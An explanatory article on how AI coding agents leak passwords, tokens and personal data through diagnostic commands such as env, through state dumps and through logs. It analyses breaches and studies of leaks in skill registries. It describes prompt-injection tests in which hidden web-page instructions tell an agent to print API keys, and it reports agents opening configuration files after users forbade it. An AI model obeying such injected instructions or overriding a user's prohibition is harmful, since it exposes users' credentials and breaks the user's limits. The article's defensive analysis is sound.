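# How AI agents leak secrets and personal data while diagnosing problems

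## What is a diagnostic action, and where does its output go?

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets the model run commands, open and edit files, and browse web pages over many steps, toward a goal that a person has set. Programmers use agents to write and maintain software, which includes finding out why a program fails. To do this, the agent works roughly as a human engineer would, reading the program's logs, printing the values the program is working with, and turning on more detailed reporting until it finds the cause. But programs also hold passwords, access keys and facts about their customers, and any of this can appear in what the agent prints. The output goes to more places than it would if an engineer had printed it on a screen, because the agent's software normally sends it to the company that runs the model and often saves copies on the way.

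Researchers don't yet know whether agents leak more while diagnosing faults than while doing other work, but they understand much better what route a leak takes.

### Diagnosis and repair

A diagnostic action is a step that an agent takes to learn why something fails, while a repair is a step that it takes to stop the failure. The type of command doesn't reliably show which of the two a step is. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a paper on securing coding agents, groups an agent's tools by their effect into Read, Write and Exec (running a program), and diagnosis uses all three. Opening a log is a read. Listing the environment variables, the named settings that a program receives when it starts, usually means running a program. Adding a temporary line of code that prints a value means writing to a file.

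Many coding agents also offer separate plan and act modes, which *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes. In plan mode the agent may inspect the code but must not modify it; in act mode it may edit files and run builds and tests. These modes roughly match diagnosis and repair, but some diagnosis needs act mode, such as rerunning a failing test with more output.

Permission checks tend to target commands that can cause damage. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) specifies a command-running tool that by default refuses `rm -rf` (delete a folder and everything in it), `sudo` (run with administrator rights), `git push` (publish code changes) and a few other commands. The list does not include a command that prints every environment variable. Such a command destroys nothing, and any harm it does comes from where its output goes.

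The main kinds of diagnostic action are these:

- Reading logs. The agent searches a service's log file for the lines just before a crash.
- Printing variables. It runs `env`, a command that lists every environment variable with its value.
- Dumping state. A state dump is a copy of much or all of what a program holds at one moment. One example is a heap snapshot, a copy of the objects in a program's working memory. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, can write one of itself, and Anthropic's *claude directory* warns that the file contains the full conversation and any credentials the process held.
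- Verbose tracing. The agent switches a network library to its most detailed setting, so that the library prints each request it sends, sometimes with the login token attached.
- Capturing web traffic. It saves a browser's record of a failed checkout, with the requests, the replies and the cookies that keep the customer logged in.
- Taking screenshots. It photographs an administration page to read an error message, and the picture also shows the customer record that happens to be open.

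Diagnostic actions differ a lot in how much they collect beyond what the question requires. A log search can return three lines, while a heap snapshot returns everything in memory, and nobody can say in advance what that includes.

### The agent loop

Every kind of output on that list reaches the model through the same cycle, which engineers call the agent loop. A host program, often called a harness, runs the loop. The model only reads text or images and produces text.

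1. The host program sends the model the user's request, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a final answer or with a tool call, such as a request to run `env`.

2. The host program checks the request against its permission rules, perhaps asks the user, and runs the command. *ParseGap* (2026) examined eight production coding agents, and all eight handed approved commands to an ordinary system shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The command usually has the reach of the person who started the agent: as Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, a host such as Claude Code runs it on the user's machine with the user's privileges. If the user can read a password file, so, without further restrictions, can the command.

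3. The host program captures what the command prints. Programs print on two channels, standard output for results and standard error for complaints, and the host collects both. The tool specification in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* even covers commands that run too long: the host stops them and returns whatever they had printed by then.

4. The host program adds this output to the history of the session. The history has to fit in the context window, the text that a model can read at a given moment.

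5. The host program sends the history back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

6. Along the way, the host program usually stores the session's messages, commands and tool output in a record called a trace.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the resending in step 5 for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each new request contains the previous one in full, with the latest output added at the end. Codex doesn't use the interface's option to refer back to an earlier response instead, mainly to keep each request self-contained and to support customers who want OpenAI to store nothing. A single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls. If a command prints a password early in a session, Codex resends the password with each later request until the history grows too long and Codex replaces it with a condensed version.

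The output goes to the model provider unless the model runs on the user's own hardware. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex can also run open models locally through programs such as Ollama.

### A running example: the payments service

Suppose a company's payments service can no longer reach its database after a routine update. The build server, which assembles and releases the company's software, starts an agent to find out why. The agent's shell has already loaded the service's settings as 40 environment variables. Most are harmless, such as the time zone, a port number and the level of detail for the logs. Eight are secrets, meaning values that give access to whoever holds them. Five variables hold the database's address, port, name, user and password, and of these only the password is secret. The other seven secrets give access to things unrelated to the database, such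 as the company's account with its card processor.

A missing or mistyped setting would explain the fault, so checking the settings makes sense. The model issues the command `env`, and the host program prints all 40 variables.

A host program can withhold some environment variables from a command. OpenAI lets Codex users choose which variables a command receives, and offers an automatic filter for KEY, SECRET and TOKEN. But a filter that looks for those words in a variable's name would miss DB_PASSWORD. In this example there is no filter, and the output goes to five places.

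The output goes first into the model's context window. The agent needs some of that output, since the model cannot find a wrong address without reading it, but the agent does not need the card processor's key.

The next copy sits in the provider's records, which may well be the best guarded of the five places. OpenAI's *Your data* says that the company's abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts and responses, and that it keeps them for up to 30 days by default. Tool output is included because it is sent as part of the prompt. Anthropic's *Data usage* gives the same 30-day standard for business customers of Claude Code, and five years for individual subscribers who let the company train on their data. Both companies offer some customers zero data retention, but it doesn't cover everything. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* allows the company to keep a session for up to two years if it is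 flagged for a policy violation. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* adds that since June 2026 the company has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, with an exception for some eligible organizations. By default, no Anthropic staff can read those retained conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

The local transcript has much weaker protection. Claude Code writes whatever passes through a tool to a plain-text file on the machine where it runs, and Anthropic says this includes any credential that a command prints. Only the operating system's file permissions protect the file, which is again kept for 30 days by default. On a laptop, the file is in one person's home folder. The build server in the example is a permanent machine that several teams share, so anyone with sufficient rights on it can open the file.

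An agent's work can also appear in the build log, the record that a build server keeps of each job. How much appears depends on settings. Anthropic publishes a version of Claude Code for GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for code hosted on GitHub. When a job starts that version with a ready-made prompt, its results go to the job's log by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*. Anthropic's *Security* (2025) explains that the full output of each command is left out because it would include the results of commands such as `env`, and anyone on the internet can read the logs of public repositories. The same document adds that GitHub's debug mode turns full output on automatically. In the example, someone has turned on debug mode. People do this when a job is failing and they want to know why, so full output goes to the log just when an agent is most likely to be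 printing variables.

GitHub masks secrets in its logs but does not guarantee the result, because a program can transform a value before printing it and because the masking covers only secrets that the current job uses. GitHub also recognizes some sensitive text by its format, including database connection strings and several types of access token. A build system that worked this way would have no list of the payments service's secrets to compare against, because the service loads them from its own settings file. The system also couldn't recognize an ordinary password by its format, because such passwords have no distinctive one.

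The last copy goes to a shared trace store, a searchable archive where engineers review what their agents did. Tracing in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents records the inputs and outputs of tool calls by default. OpenAI warns that these may contain sensitive data and provides a switch to leave them out. Codex exports session events only if the user turns the export on, but the exported events include a snippet of each tool's output. The payments company has full tracing on, and its whole engineering department can search the archive.

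The agent may then report only that the database address is wrong. A check of that answer would find no secret. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out in their survey of agent privacy, *Agents That Know Too Much*, that sensitive information passes through an agent's intermediate steps long before there is an answer to check.

### Secrets, personal data and proper flows

The company's options depend on whether the output held secrets or personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. It can rotate a secret, which means replacing it so that the exposed copies stop working. If an unmasked secret reaches a job's log, GitHub advises deleting the log and rotating the secret. Anthropic notes that removing a stored key from a repository leaves the key itself valid, so the owner must also delete it in the account that issued it. Once the payments company has replaced its eight secrets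 and cancelled the old ones, the copies in all five places are useless, including any that nobody knew about, though rotation does not undo what a thief did in the meantime. Now suppose the agent had instead opened the service's request log and printed customers' names, home addresses and purchases. The company can't replace that information. It can only find and delete the copies, and any it misses will still reveal the same details. A few items fall in between, such as card numbers, which a bank can replace. A leaked secret can also expose personal data, since a working database password gives access to the table that holds all the customers' records.

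The payments service itself has to hold the password, so we need a way to tell which copies are improper. Under contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which it takes place. As Lahjouji and Colaco summarize the theory, whether a flow is proper depends on the context, the roles of sender and recipient, and the norms that govern the transfer, not on secrecy alone. The password may go from the settings file to the payments service, because that is what the file is for. If it ends up in an archive that the whole engineering department can search, it has reached people who have no part in connecting to the database. The theory also distinguishes what an agent has permission to do from what it should do. The agent had every technical right to run `env`, for example, but that didn't make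 running it appropriate. An exposure, then, occurs when a secret or personal data reaches a place or a reader that the task did not require. The build log and the trace store are easy cases. The provider's records are harder, because the company has agreed to the 30 days in its contract, but the customers whose addresses pass through may never have heard of the provider.

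## Why can an action that only reads do lasting harm?

The payments agent's `env` command changed nothing, so any harm comes later, if someone finds one of the five copies and uses what is in it. That could happen after any kind of work that prints a secret, so the claim that diagnosis is especially risky needs further support. Six arguments for it have some plausibility:

- An agent that doesn't know the cause of a fault tends to collect more than it needs.
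- State dumps hold many secrets at once.
- The agent's software copies output without anyone deciding that it should.
- Permission systems often treat reading as safe.
- A successful diagnosis gives no sign that anything leaked.
- Nobody can take back a disclosure.

Some of these claims are better supported than others. Much of the evidence comes from two breaches in which people, rather than AI agents, did the debugging.

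### Two breaches without AI agents

Okta runs login systems for other companies. In its first advisory on the breach, Okta (2023) explained that when a customer has trouble, support staff ask for an HTTP Archive (HAR) file, a recording of the customer's browser activity that lets them reproduce the problem. The recording can include cookies and session tokens, which keep a user logged in. Anyone with a valid session token can act as that user without knowing the password.

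In September 2023 an intruder got into the system where Okta kept these files. Bradbury (2023) gives the company's account in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*. The intruder used a service account, a login meant for software, and most likely got its password through an Okta employee's personal Google account. Over 19 days the intruder had access to files from 134 customers, and used session tokens from the recordings to take over the sessions of five of those customers.

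Customers noticed the intrusion before Okta did. 1Password, which makes a password manager, reported suspicious activity on September 29, but Okta at first suspected that malware or a phishing message had compromised 1Password. Okta's investigators missed the downloads for 14 days because they were checking one type of log entry, while the intruder's route through the support system produced another. They found the right entries only after BeyondTrust, another customer, gave them an IP address that the intruder had used.

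Microsoft's case is weaker evidence because the company's account of it changed. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. The group forged login tokens using a Microsoft signing key, a secret that certifies tokens as genuine.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) offered an explanation that September. A signing system had crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a snapshot of the crashed program. Microsoft's software was supposed to strip secrets from such files, but a timing bug left the key in this one. Staff believed the file contained no secrets and moved it from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the company's internet-connected network. A scan for credentials missed the key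 there, and the hackers later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft had no logs of the theft and described this as only the most probable route.

In March 2024 Microsoft added a correction to the same page, saying it had found no crash dump that contained the key. The timing bug had affected whether the dump could leave the secure environment, not whether it contained the key. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that the key left the secure environment through operational errors and that the hackers reached it in a debugging environment. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, found that Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses but did not know how or when the hackers got the key. Microsoft acknowledged to the Board in November 2023 that its explanation was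 inaccurate, and corrected the page four months later, after repeated questions.

Microsoft's investigators still consider a debugging environment the most likely place for one of the company's most valuable secrets to have leaked, but the story of the key in the crash dump is unconfirmed.

Programmers have known about this sort of leak since at least 2006, when two entries describing it were added to a catalogue of common software weaknesses published by the research organization MITRE. *CWE-532* covers programs that write sensitive information to a log file, which often gives attackers an "additional, less-protected path" to it. *CWE-215* covers sensitive information in debugging code, which attackers may see if that code is still on when the software goes into use. MITRE's examples include a build log that contained the password for a private key, and a file-transfer program that showed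 the user's password on screen in debug mode.

Both entries describe flaws in a program's code, and MITRE rates automated code analysis as highly effective at finding them. This analysis can't find an `env` command that an agent composes while it works, because the command isn't in the code.

### Broad capture and automatic copies

People and agents diagnosing a fault don't yet know its cause, so they have reason to look broadly. The payments agent didn't know which setting was wrong, and `env` showed all 40 in one step. Similarly, if Okta's support staff can't tell which of a browser's requests went wrong, the obvious thing to ask for is a recording of the whole session.

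Agents are drawn to collect everything, but they can often collect less with little extra effort. The payments fault concerned a database connection, so printing only the five database variables would have been just as quick as running `env`. Broad output also hinders diagnosis by filling the context window and making the useful line harder to find. Finding out how often agents choose a broad command when a narrow one would do requires measurement.

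The argument about state dumps is stronger because it follows from how programs work. A company can keep its database password encrypted in a vault, but the payments service needs the actual password each time it connects. So the password has to be in the program's settings or memory in usable form, at least for a while, and a full copy of the settings or memory will include it. The Microsoft key is an extreme example of how much access one such secret can give. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the key, combined with another flaw in Microsoft's login system, gave full access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, its email service for organizations.

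Software can remove secrets from a dump before anyone sees it, so the danger depends on how well the removal works. Even after the correction, Microsoft reported that its investigation had found limitations in its credential-scanning technology.

Agents differ most from the people in these two cases in that their output is copied automatically. An Okta customer had to upload the recording, and according to Microsoft's original account, staff had to move the dump to another network. Each transfer gave someone a chance to ask what was in the file, even if nobody did. In the payments example, the output reaches all five places without anyone deciding whether that particular output should be copied.

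The copies can be useful, though, because a trace shows which secrets an agent printed and when, so the company knows which ones to replace. An engineer who prints the same variables on a screen may leave no record. Microsoft couldn't confirm its theory partly because it no longer had the relevant logs.

### What permission systems check

The documentation of four coding products mostly supports the claim that permission systems treat reading as safe. The clearest example is GitHub's documentation for Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. The agent can search, read files and run read-only commands without approval, but needs approval to edit files or run destructive commands. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* says the approvals are meant to prevent changes that the user didn't intend, but printing a password doesn't change anything.

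Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, has similar defaults. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, common read-only commands run automatically, while `rm` and `del`, which delete files, need approval. Users can write a rule that requires approval for a particular command, but in sessions that run on Copilot, the software may approve a read-only command before it checks that rule. Microsoft advises requiring approval for edits to files that hold secrets. The editor also requires approval for some file reads, separate from approval for edits.

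OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that even in Codex's strict "untrusted" setting, the agent runs read operations known to be safe without asking for approval. Users can turn on an automatic reviewer that checks for credential probing, meaning attempts to find passwords and keys, but it examines only actions that already need approval. Actions that stay inside the sandbox, the restricted area where Codex runs commands, get no extra review. The cloud version of Codex probably handles the problem better. User-configured secrets are available while the system installs software, but the system removes them before the agent starts work, so the agent can't print them by running `env`.

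Claude Code is the most mixed case. Anthropic says it has a built-in list of read-only commands that normally run without a prompt, including `cat` and `tail`, which print files, and `grep`, which searches them. But when a user has asked to review actions by hand, Claude Code prompts before running `ps`, which lists running programs, in any form that could print environment variables, evidently to guard against this kind of leak.

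Claude Code also has an auto mode, now the default for interactive terminal sessions, in which a second model called a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic lists "Printing a live credential or token into the transcript or a file" among the actions the classifier blocks by default. That describes the payments agent's command almost exactly, so at least some permission systems do guard against disclosure.

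The rule has limits. Read-only actions in the working directory generally skip the classifier. When Claude Code does send an action to the classifier, it leaves out the results of earlier tool calls so that hostile text in a file can't influence the decision. The classifier therefore has to judge a command by its likely output. It can recognize `env` as risky, but it has much less evidence when an agent searches an ordinary log that happens to contain a password.

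Asking the user about every read probably wouldn't help much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product, but people who approve a clearly dangerous command are unlikely to refuse a read-only command such as `env`.

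### Noticing a leak and undoing it

A bad repair is often easy to notice. If the agent mistypes the new database address, the service still can't connect, and somebody looks again. A leak has no effect on the service, so the payments company's engineers would see a working connection and have no reason to open the log that holds their eight secrets.

The theft of those secrets could be just as hard to notice. Okta first heard of its breach from customers, and Microsoft heard of its own from the US State Department, which spotted the intrusion on June 15, 2023. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the department had written its own alert using a log that Microsoft made available only to customers who had a premium service.

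A company can still discover such a leak by searching its logs and archives for the secrets it knows it has, but someone has to do this even though the job appears to have gone well.

Nobody can take back a disclosure of personal data, but the owner of a leaked secret can rotate it. Rotation works only if the owner knows about the leak and replaces every leaked secret. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, was one of the five Okta customers whose sessions the intruder took over. In *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues describe how the company discovered on October 18, 2023 that attackers had used a token stolen from Okta to enter its systems. Cloudflare meant to replace every credential that the breach had exposed.

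Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas acknowledge in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that Cloudflare failed to replace four of thousands of leaked credentials because staff wrongly believed nobody was using them. In mid-November an intruder used those four to get into Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database, and later its source code. Cloudflare responded by replacing more than 5,000 credentials and deleting every HAR file on the wiki, in case any contained tokens. The emergency work lasted until January 5.

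Microsoft had intended to retire its key in March 2021, more than two years before the intrusion, though it knew of no leak. It delayed the change, and the key still worked when the hackers used it.

### The payments service: 40 copies

If five places each hold the same eight secrets, there are 40 copies but only five separate chances to steal them. A thief who gets into any one place gets all eight secrets, so the chance of a loss depends on the number of places.

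Suppose that each place has a 0.2% chance of a breach before the company replaces the secrets, and that the breaches are independent of each other. The chance that all five places stay safe is 0.998 multiplied by itself five times:

0.998⁵ ≈ 0.990

The chance of at least one breach is therefore about 1%, and any one breach exposes all eight secrets.

The 0.2% is invented for illustration, and the real figure surely differs from place to place, since the provider's records are probably harder to break into than a shared build server. The places also aren't fully independent, because one engineer's stolen login might open both the build log and the trace store. If a breach of one place always meant a breach of all five, the overall chance would be only 0.2%, though the thief would still get everything.

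If the agent printed only the five database variables, the chance of a breach would stay at 1%, but a breach would expose one secret instead of eight. If the company kept the output out of the build log and the trace store, only three places would hold it, and the chance of a breach would fall to about 0.6%.

Delay in replacing the secrets matters more than either. If the company took ten times as long, with the copies still in place and the same risk each day, the chance would rise to about 9.5%. A company that never learns of the leak has no particular reason to replace the secrets.

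### When is diagnosis disproportionately risky?

Even if every argument above were correct, diagnosis might not cause more than its share of leaks. To test that, "disproportionate" needs a definition:

disproportion ratio = (share of incidents caused by diagnostic actions) ÷ (share of all actions that are diagnostic)

A ratio above 1 means that diagnostic actions account for a larger share of incidents than of all actions. Suppose a study finds that 70% of an agent's leaks come from diagnostic actions. If 80% of the agent's actions are diagnostic, the ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.80 = 0.875, so diagnostic actions do not cause a disproportionate share of the leaks. The other 20% of actions cause 30% of the leaks, a ratio of 1.5, so a diagnostic action is a little more than half as likely to leak as a non-diagnostic one. If only 35% of the agent's actions were diagnostic, the same 70% of leaks would give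 a ratio of 2.

To tell whether diagnostic actions leak more than their share, someone has to count actions as well as leaks. Dividing diagnosis's share of leaks by its share of actions gives a ratio, but that ratio has weaknesses. When 80% of actions are diagnostic, it can't go above 1.25, even if diagnosis causes every leak. It also depends on what counts as one action. An agent that splits one `env` into ten smaller commands prints the same secrets but raises the share of its actions that are diagnostic, which lowers the ratio.

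The ratio also gives every incident equal weight, and deletions and other writes may well do more harm per event. If the payments agent deleted the customer table, the company would probably start losing sales within the hour. On the invented figures, the printed secrets would harm nobody 99 times out of 100, so a breach would have to do about 100 times as much harm as the deletion for the two actions to be equally harmful on average. Some breaches could do that much harm. When Anthropic graded real sessions for harm on a scale from 0 to 10, it gave deleting rows from a production database as an example of a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code as an example of a 10.

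One reply to this objection is that people notice writes sooner and can often reverse them. Deleting a table, for example, stops the service, and a backup may restore the table. The Cloudflare intrusion partly supports this reply. The intruder began probing on November 14 and read internal tickets and wiki pages over the following days without setting off an alarm. The alert that exposed the intrusion came on November 23, two minutes after the intruder added an account to an administrator group, which is a write. But Prince and colleagues record two earlier writes that went unnoticed at the time: the intruder had created a user account a week before and installed remote-control software the previous day. A change to who has access can leave the service running, so it can stay hidden, as a leaked password can.

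## How common are leaks through debugging output?

Two research teams looked for leaks through printed output in large collections of skills, the installable packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. One team found such leaks in about 2.1% of skills, and the other found them in about 0.3%. Both counted print statements that skill authors had written in advance. In the payments example, the agent itself decided to run `env`, and researchers have much less evidence about how often agents do that.

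A skill usually consists of a text file describing what the skill does and when to use it, plus scripts that carry it out. Whatever a script prints enters the model's context window, like any other command's output. If a programmer adds a line that prints the login token while testing a skill and forgets to remove it, every later user's token goes to the model.

### Running skills with fake secrets

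In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 current and past skills in the SkillsMP marketplace as of February 12, 2026. They then narrowed the sample in three stages.

1. They searched the skills for signs of a secret, such as the opening characters of a common type of key. They kept a skill if its code passed such a value to a function that prints, writes files or sends data over the network, or if its instructions handled secrets in a suspicious way. This left 3,156 skills.

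2. They had Claude Code run each of these skills in an isolated container stocked with fake secrets. Each fake secret carried a marker unique to that skill, so the team could trace any copy. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times under attack, with hostile instructions hidden in material that the skill would read, such as a web page telling it to output the API key (a secret that identifies a program to an online service). A skill stayed in the study if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one attack, and 1,427 did.

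3. Three of the authors compared what each skill did with what its documentation promised. They cleared 907 skills that were sending a secret where it was supposed to go, and confirmed problems in the other 520.

Of the 520 affected skills, 83 were malicious and 437 leaked through carelessness. Some skills had several faults, so there were 1,708 faults in total, 1,371 of them careless. Chen and colleagues put 1,007 of the careless faults, found in 352 skills, into a category that consists mainly of print and logging statements. Their headline result, that debug logging accounts for 73.5% of vulnerabilities, is this category's share of the careless faults (1,007 ÷ 1,371). Its share of all faults, including the malicious ones, is about 59% (1,007 ÷ 1,708).

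One example comes from a skill that connects agents to Google Workspace, Google's office software. In simplified form, the code is:

```javascript
console.log(JSON.stringify({ access: accessToken, refresh: refreshToken }));
```

In JavaScript, `console.log` prints to standard output. This statement prints two login tokens: an access token, which opens the user's account, and a refresh token, which can obtain a new access token when the old one expires. Once the tokens are in the context window, an attacker only has to get the agent to repeat its own output. Chen and colleagues used hidden instructions to confirm this leak in the sandbox.

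This code may not have been written for debugging. Scripts often print results in this format for other programs to read, and the author may have meant the tokens to be the output. The category also includes secrets that appear in replies from online services. So an unknown share of the 1,007 faults is unrelated to debugging.

The paper also seems to overstate how often these skills leak in normal use. Chen and colleagues report that 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) leak during normal execution. But by their breakdown, 237 of the careless skills leaked in at most one of three ordinary runs and qualified only because they leaked under attack. So at most 283 skills (54%) leaked in most of their ordinary runs.

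### Reading the code of a whole registry

Li and colleagues looked for the same kind of leak in ClawHub, another public registry, but they mainly read the code instead of running it. They collected all 48,682 skills that ClawHub listed in March 2026.

An automated query looked for leaked secrets by tracing values that each program reads from environment variables or credential files to any statement that prints them. It flagged 2,511 skills, about 5% of the registry. Most were false alarms, because the query can't distinguish a password from a harmless setting that a program reads in the same way.

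The team then checked the few lines around each print statement for signs of a credential, such as a variable name that mentions a key, and found them in 433 skills. One author read all 433 cases, and a second independently checked 150 of them and agreed on every one. Only 22 skills printed a real secret. The others printed things like a server's name, a file path, the name of a credential without its value, or a value with most of its characters masked.

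Nearly all the remaining skills, 2,075 of them, had no such signs near the print statement. Li and colleagues read a random 100 of these and found 6 leaks, which suggests about 125 in the whole group:

2,075 × 0.06 ≈ 125

In five of the six, the program read the secret in a different function or file from the one that printed it, so the lines near the print statement didn't show that the printed value was secret. Checking more lines around it added hundreds of skills to the list, but only 1 of the 34 that the team sampled was a real leak.

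Adding the 22 confirmed leaks gives about 147 skills, or 0.3% of the registry. The estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on six cases. With the 95% confidence interval that Li and colleagues give for their sample, the total could be about 80 to 280 skills, or 0.16% to 0.58%.

### Why do the rates differ sevenfold?

| | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | SkillsMP, February 2026 | ClawHub, March 2026 |
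| Skills examined | 17,022, a random sample | 48,682, the whole registry |
| Main method | Running skills with fake secrets | Tracing secrets through code, then reading it |
| Secrets covered | Nine types, including login tokens | Values from environment variables and credential files |
| What counts as a leak | A secret in any channel that the skill's stated purpose doesn't require | A real secret value in printed output |
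| Skills that leak through output | 352 | About 147, of which 22 are confirmed |
| Rate | 2.1% | 0.3% |

Neither malicious skills nor sampling error explains the gap between Chen's rate and Li's. Both figures are meant to exclude malicious skills, and even the top of Li's range is less than a third of Chen's rate.

One explanation, from Li and colleagues, is that running a skill also reveals secrets that exist only while the program runs. The Google Workspace tokens may be an example. A login server normally issues such tokens during the session, so a query that starts from environment variables and credential files could miss them. This explanation fits both papers' descriptions of their methods, but nobody has measured how much of the gap it explains. Chen and colleagues also ran only the 3,156 skills that had passed their first filter, so running the code could not find leaks in the other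 13,866.

The attacks probably account for a larger part of the difference. Of the careless skills, 237 qualified only under attack, which leaves 200. So between 115 and 200 of the 352 skills that leaked through output did so regularly in ordinary runs. That is 0.7% to 1.2% of the sample, or two to four times Li's rate instead of seven. This comparison may slightly understate Chen and colleagues' rate relative to Li's, because an ordinary run may never reach a faulty print statement that a person reading the code would notice.

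Some of the leaks under attack may also have come from the agent rather than the skill. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction to output an API key can print the key itself, whatever the skill's code contains. Li and colleagues saw something similar when they tested 200 skills for a flaw that lets an attacker run commands. Their attack worked with 97 of the skills, but in 95 of those cases the agent's own shell ran the attacker's command before the skill started. But Chen's attacks produced leaks with only 328 of the 3,156 skills, so Claude Code was not obeying every hidden instruction it read. It is not known how many of the 237 leaks came from the agent.

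The two registries may also differ in how many of their skills contain code. Only 44.3% of ClawHub's do, and a skill with only instructions has no print statement to count. Among ClawHub skills with code, Li's rate is about 0.7%. Chen and colleagues don't report what share of SkillsMP skills contain code, though their keyword search puts it at 40% or more. If only skills with code are compared, the gap would shrink from sevenfold to threefold if all SkillsMP skills contained code, but would stay the same if the share was about the same as ClawHub's.

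Other explanations are more speculative. Both teams warn that rates may vary between registries, and SkillsMP's list included old skills that their authors may have stopped maintaining. Li and colleagues counted every copy in the 2,538 groups of nearly identical skills they found on ClawHub, so one author's habits can raise or lower the rate. The fake secrets may also have affected Chen's rate. Real services reject fake keys, so many sandbox runs probably ended in errors. Programs often print more after an error, which would push the rate up, but code that runs only after a successful login could not have leaked anything.

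The attacks and the share of skills with code could together explain most of the gap, but the second explanation depends on a number that nobody has published. Running both methods on the same set of skills would resolve much of the uncertainty. Until then, a fair estimate is that 3 to 21 in every thousand skills print a secret where a model can read it.

### What the skill studies leave out

Even a precise leak rate for skills would not show how often agents leak secrets while diagnosing faults. The skill's author chose what the script prints, and the agent may not know that the output includes anything sensitive, so even a careful agent could leak a token this way. An agent could also leak secrets without installing any skills, for example by carelessly running `env`.

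Chen's 73.5% is a share of faults. Neither study counts actions, so the figure can't show whether diagnosis is disproportionately risky.

Both studies also count every skill equally, no matter how many people install it. Li and colleagues report 529,181 total downloads for the 381 skills with at least one confirmed flaw, but only 22 of those skills printed credentials.

### Secrets in committed code

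Much larger numbers are available for secrets in commits, the saved changes that make up a program's history. GitGuardian, which sells tools that find such secrets, counted 28,649,024 new ones in public commits on GitHub during 2025, 34% more than the year before (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). Public commits grew faster, by about 43% to 1.94 billion according to GitGuardian, so secrets per commit fell by roughly 6%.

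SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* reports that GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of commits that credited Claude Code as a co-author, against 1.5% of all public commits. Claude Code may not have caused the difference, because people who build software with an agent may have less experience handling secrets or may work on projects that need more keys.

By contrast, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found security warning signs in a smaller share of pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project) from five coding agents than of those from people. Of the agents' pull requests, 2.9% contained any of the signs that the study looked for. When the researchers compared pull requests of similar size, they found a difference in the density of these signs only among the largest.

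*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) examined 4,022 pull requests in which agents took part and found 74 genuine secrets. Human collaborators had added about two thirds of them and agents the rest. Without knowing how much code each group wrote, we can't tell which was more careless. Automated checks and human reviewers missed 60 of the 74 before the code was merged.

One category in Sakib and colleagues' study comes closer to debugging output. It combines secrets written to logs with debug modes left on and missing encryption. This category accounted for 163 of the 8,701 problems they found, so logged secrets were less than 2% of the total. In Chen's study, print and logging statements accounted for 59% of all faults. The two figures are hard to compare because logging's share depends on what else a study counts, and Sakib and colleagues looked for a much wider range of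 problems. Of the problems they found, 82% concerned the software that a project depends on.

A smaller experiment, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), tested four coding agents under different arrangements for enforcing a project's written rules. No secret reached the application code in any of the tests. This is reassuring only about the code, since an agent can print a password to its context window and still write code that contains no secrets. These studies of code would all miss the payments agent's `env` command, because the agent never saved the command's output to the project.

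### Secrets in real sessions

Researchers have to look at session records to measure what agents print. In *SlotGuard*, Xia and Park (2026) describe a case very close to the payments example. While auditing agents' session logs, they found that a debugging command, `ps`, had printed an API key. `ps` can show the full command that started each running program. One running experiment's command included the key as a fallback in case an environment variable was empty, so the key appeared in the output and went to the model provider.

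Here, a real diagnostic action exposed a key. Xia and Park point out that a scanner could easily miss a key in that position if it looks only for simple assignments or for the key formats of particular companies. But this is one example, and they don't report how many sessions they audited or how many contained secrets. The data they used to test their protective software was also largely artificial.

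In *LLM Coding Agents Are Munching Your Secrets*, software consultant Roleke (2025) put realistic fake secrets in six open-source projects and recorded everything that Codex and Claude Code sent to their providers. When asked to help set up a project, every agent sent at least one secret on every run. When asked to add a small feature, the agents sent fewer secrets, but in most projects, every agent still sent at least one. Some agents opened configuration files even after being told never to do so.

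These results suggest that the task affects how much an agent reads, which partly supports the claim about diagnosis. But they provide little evidence about diagnosis itself, since none of Roleke's five prompts asked an agent to find a fault. The test was also small, the models are more than a year old, and Roleke's company sells a product that intercepts secrets before they reach a provider.

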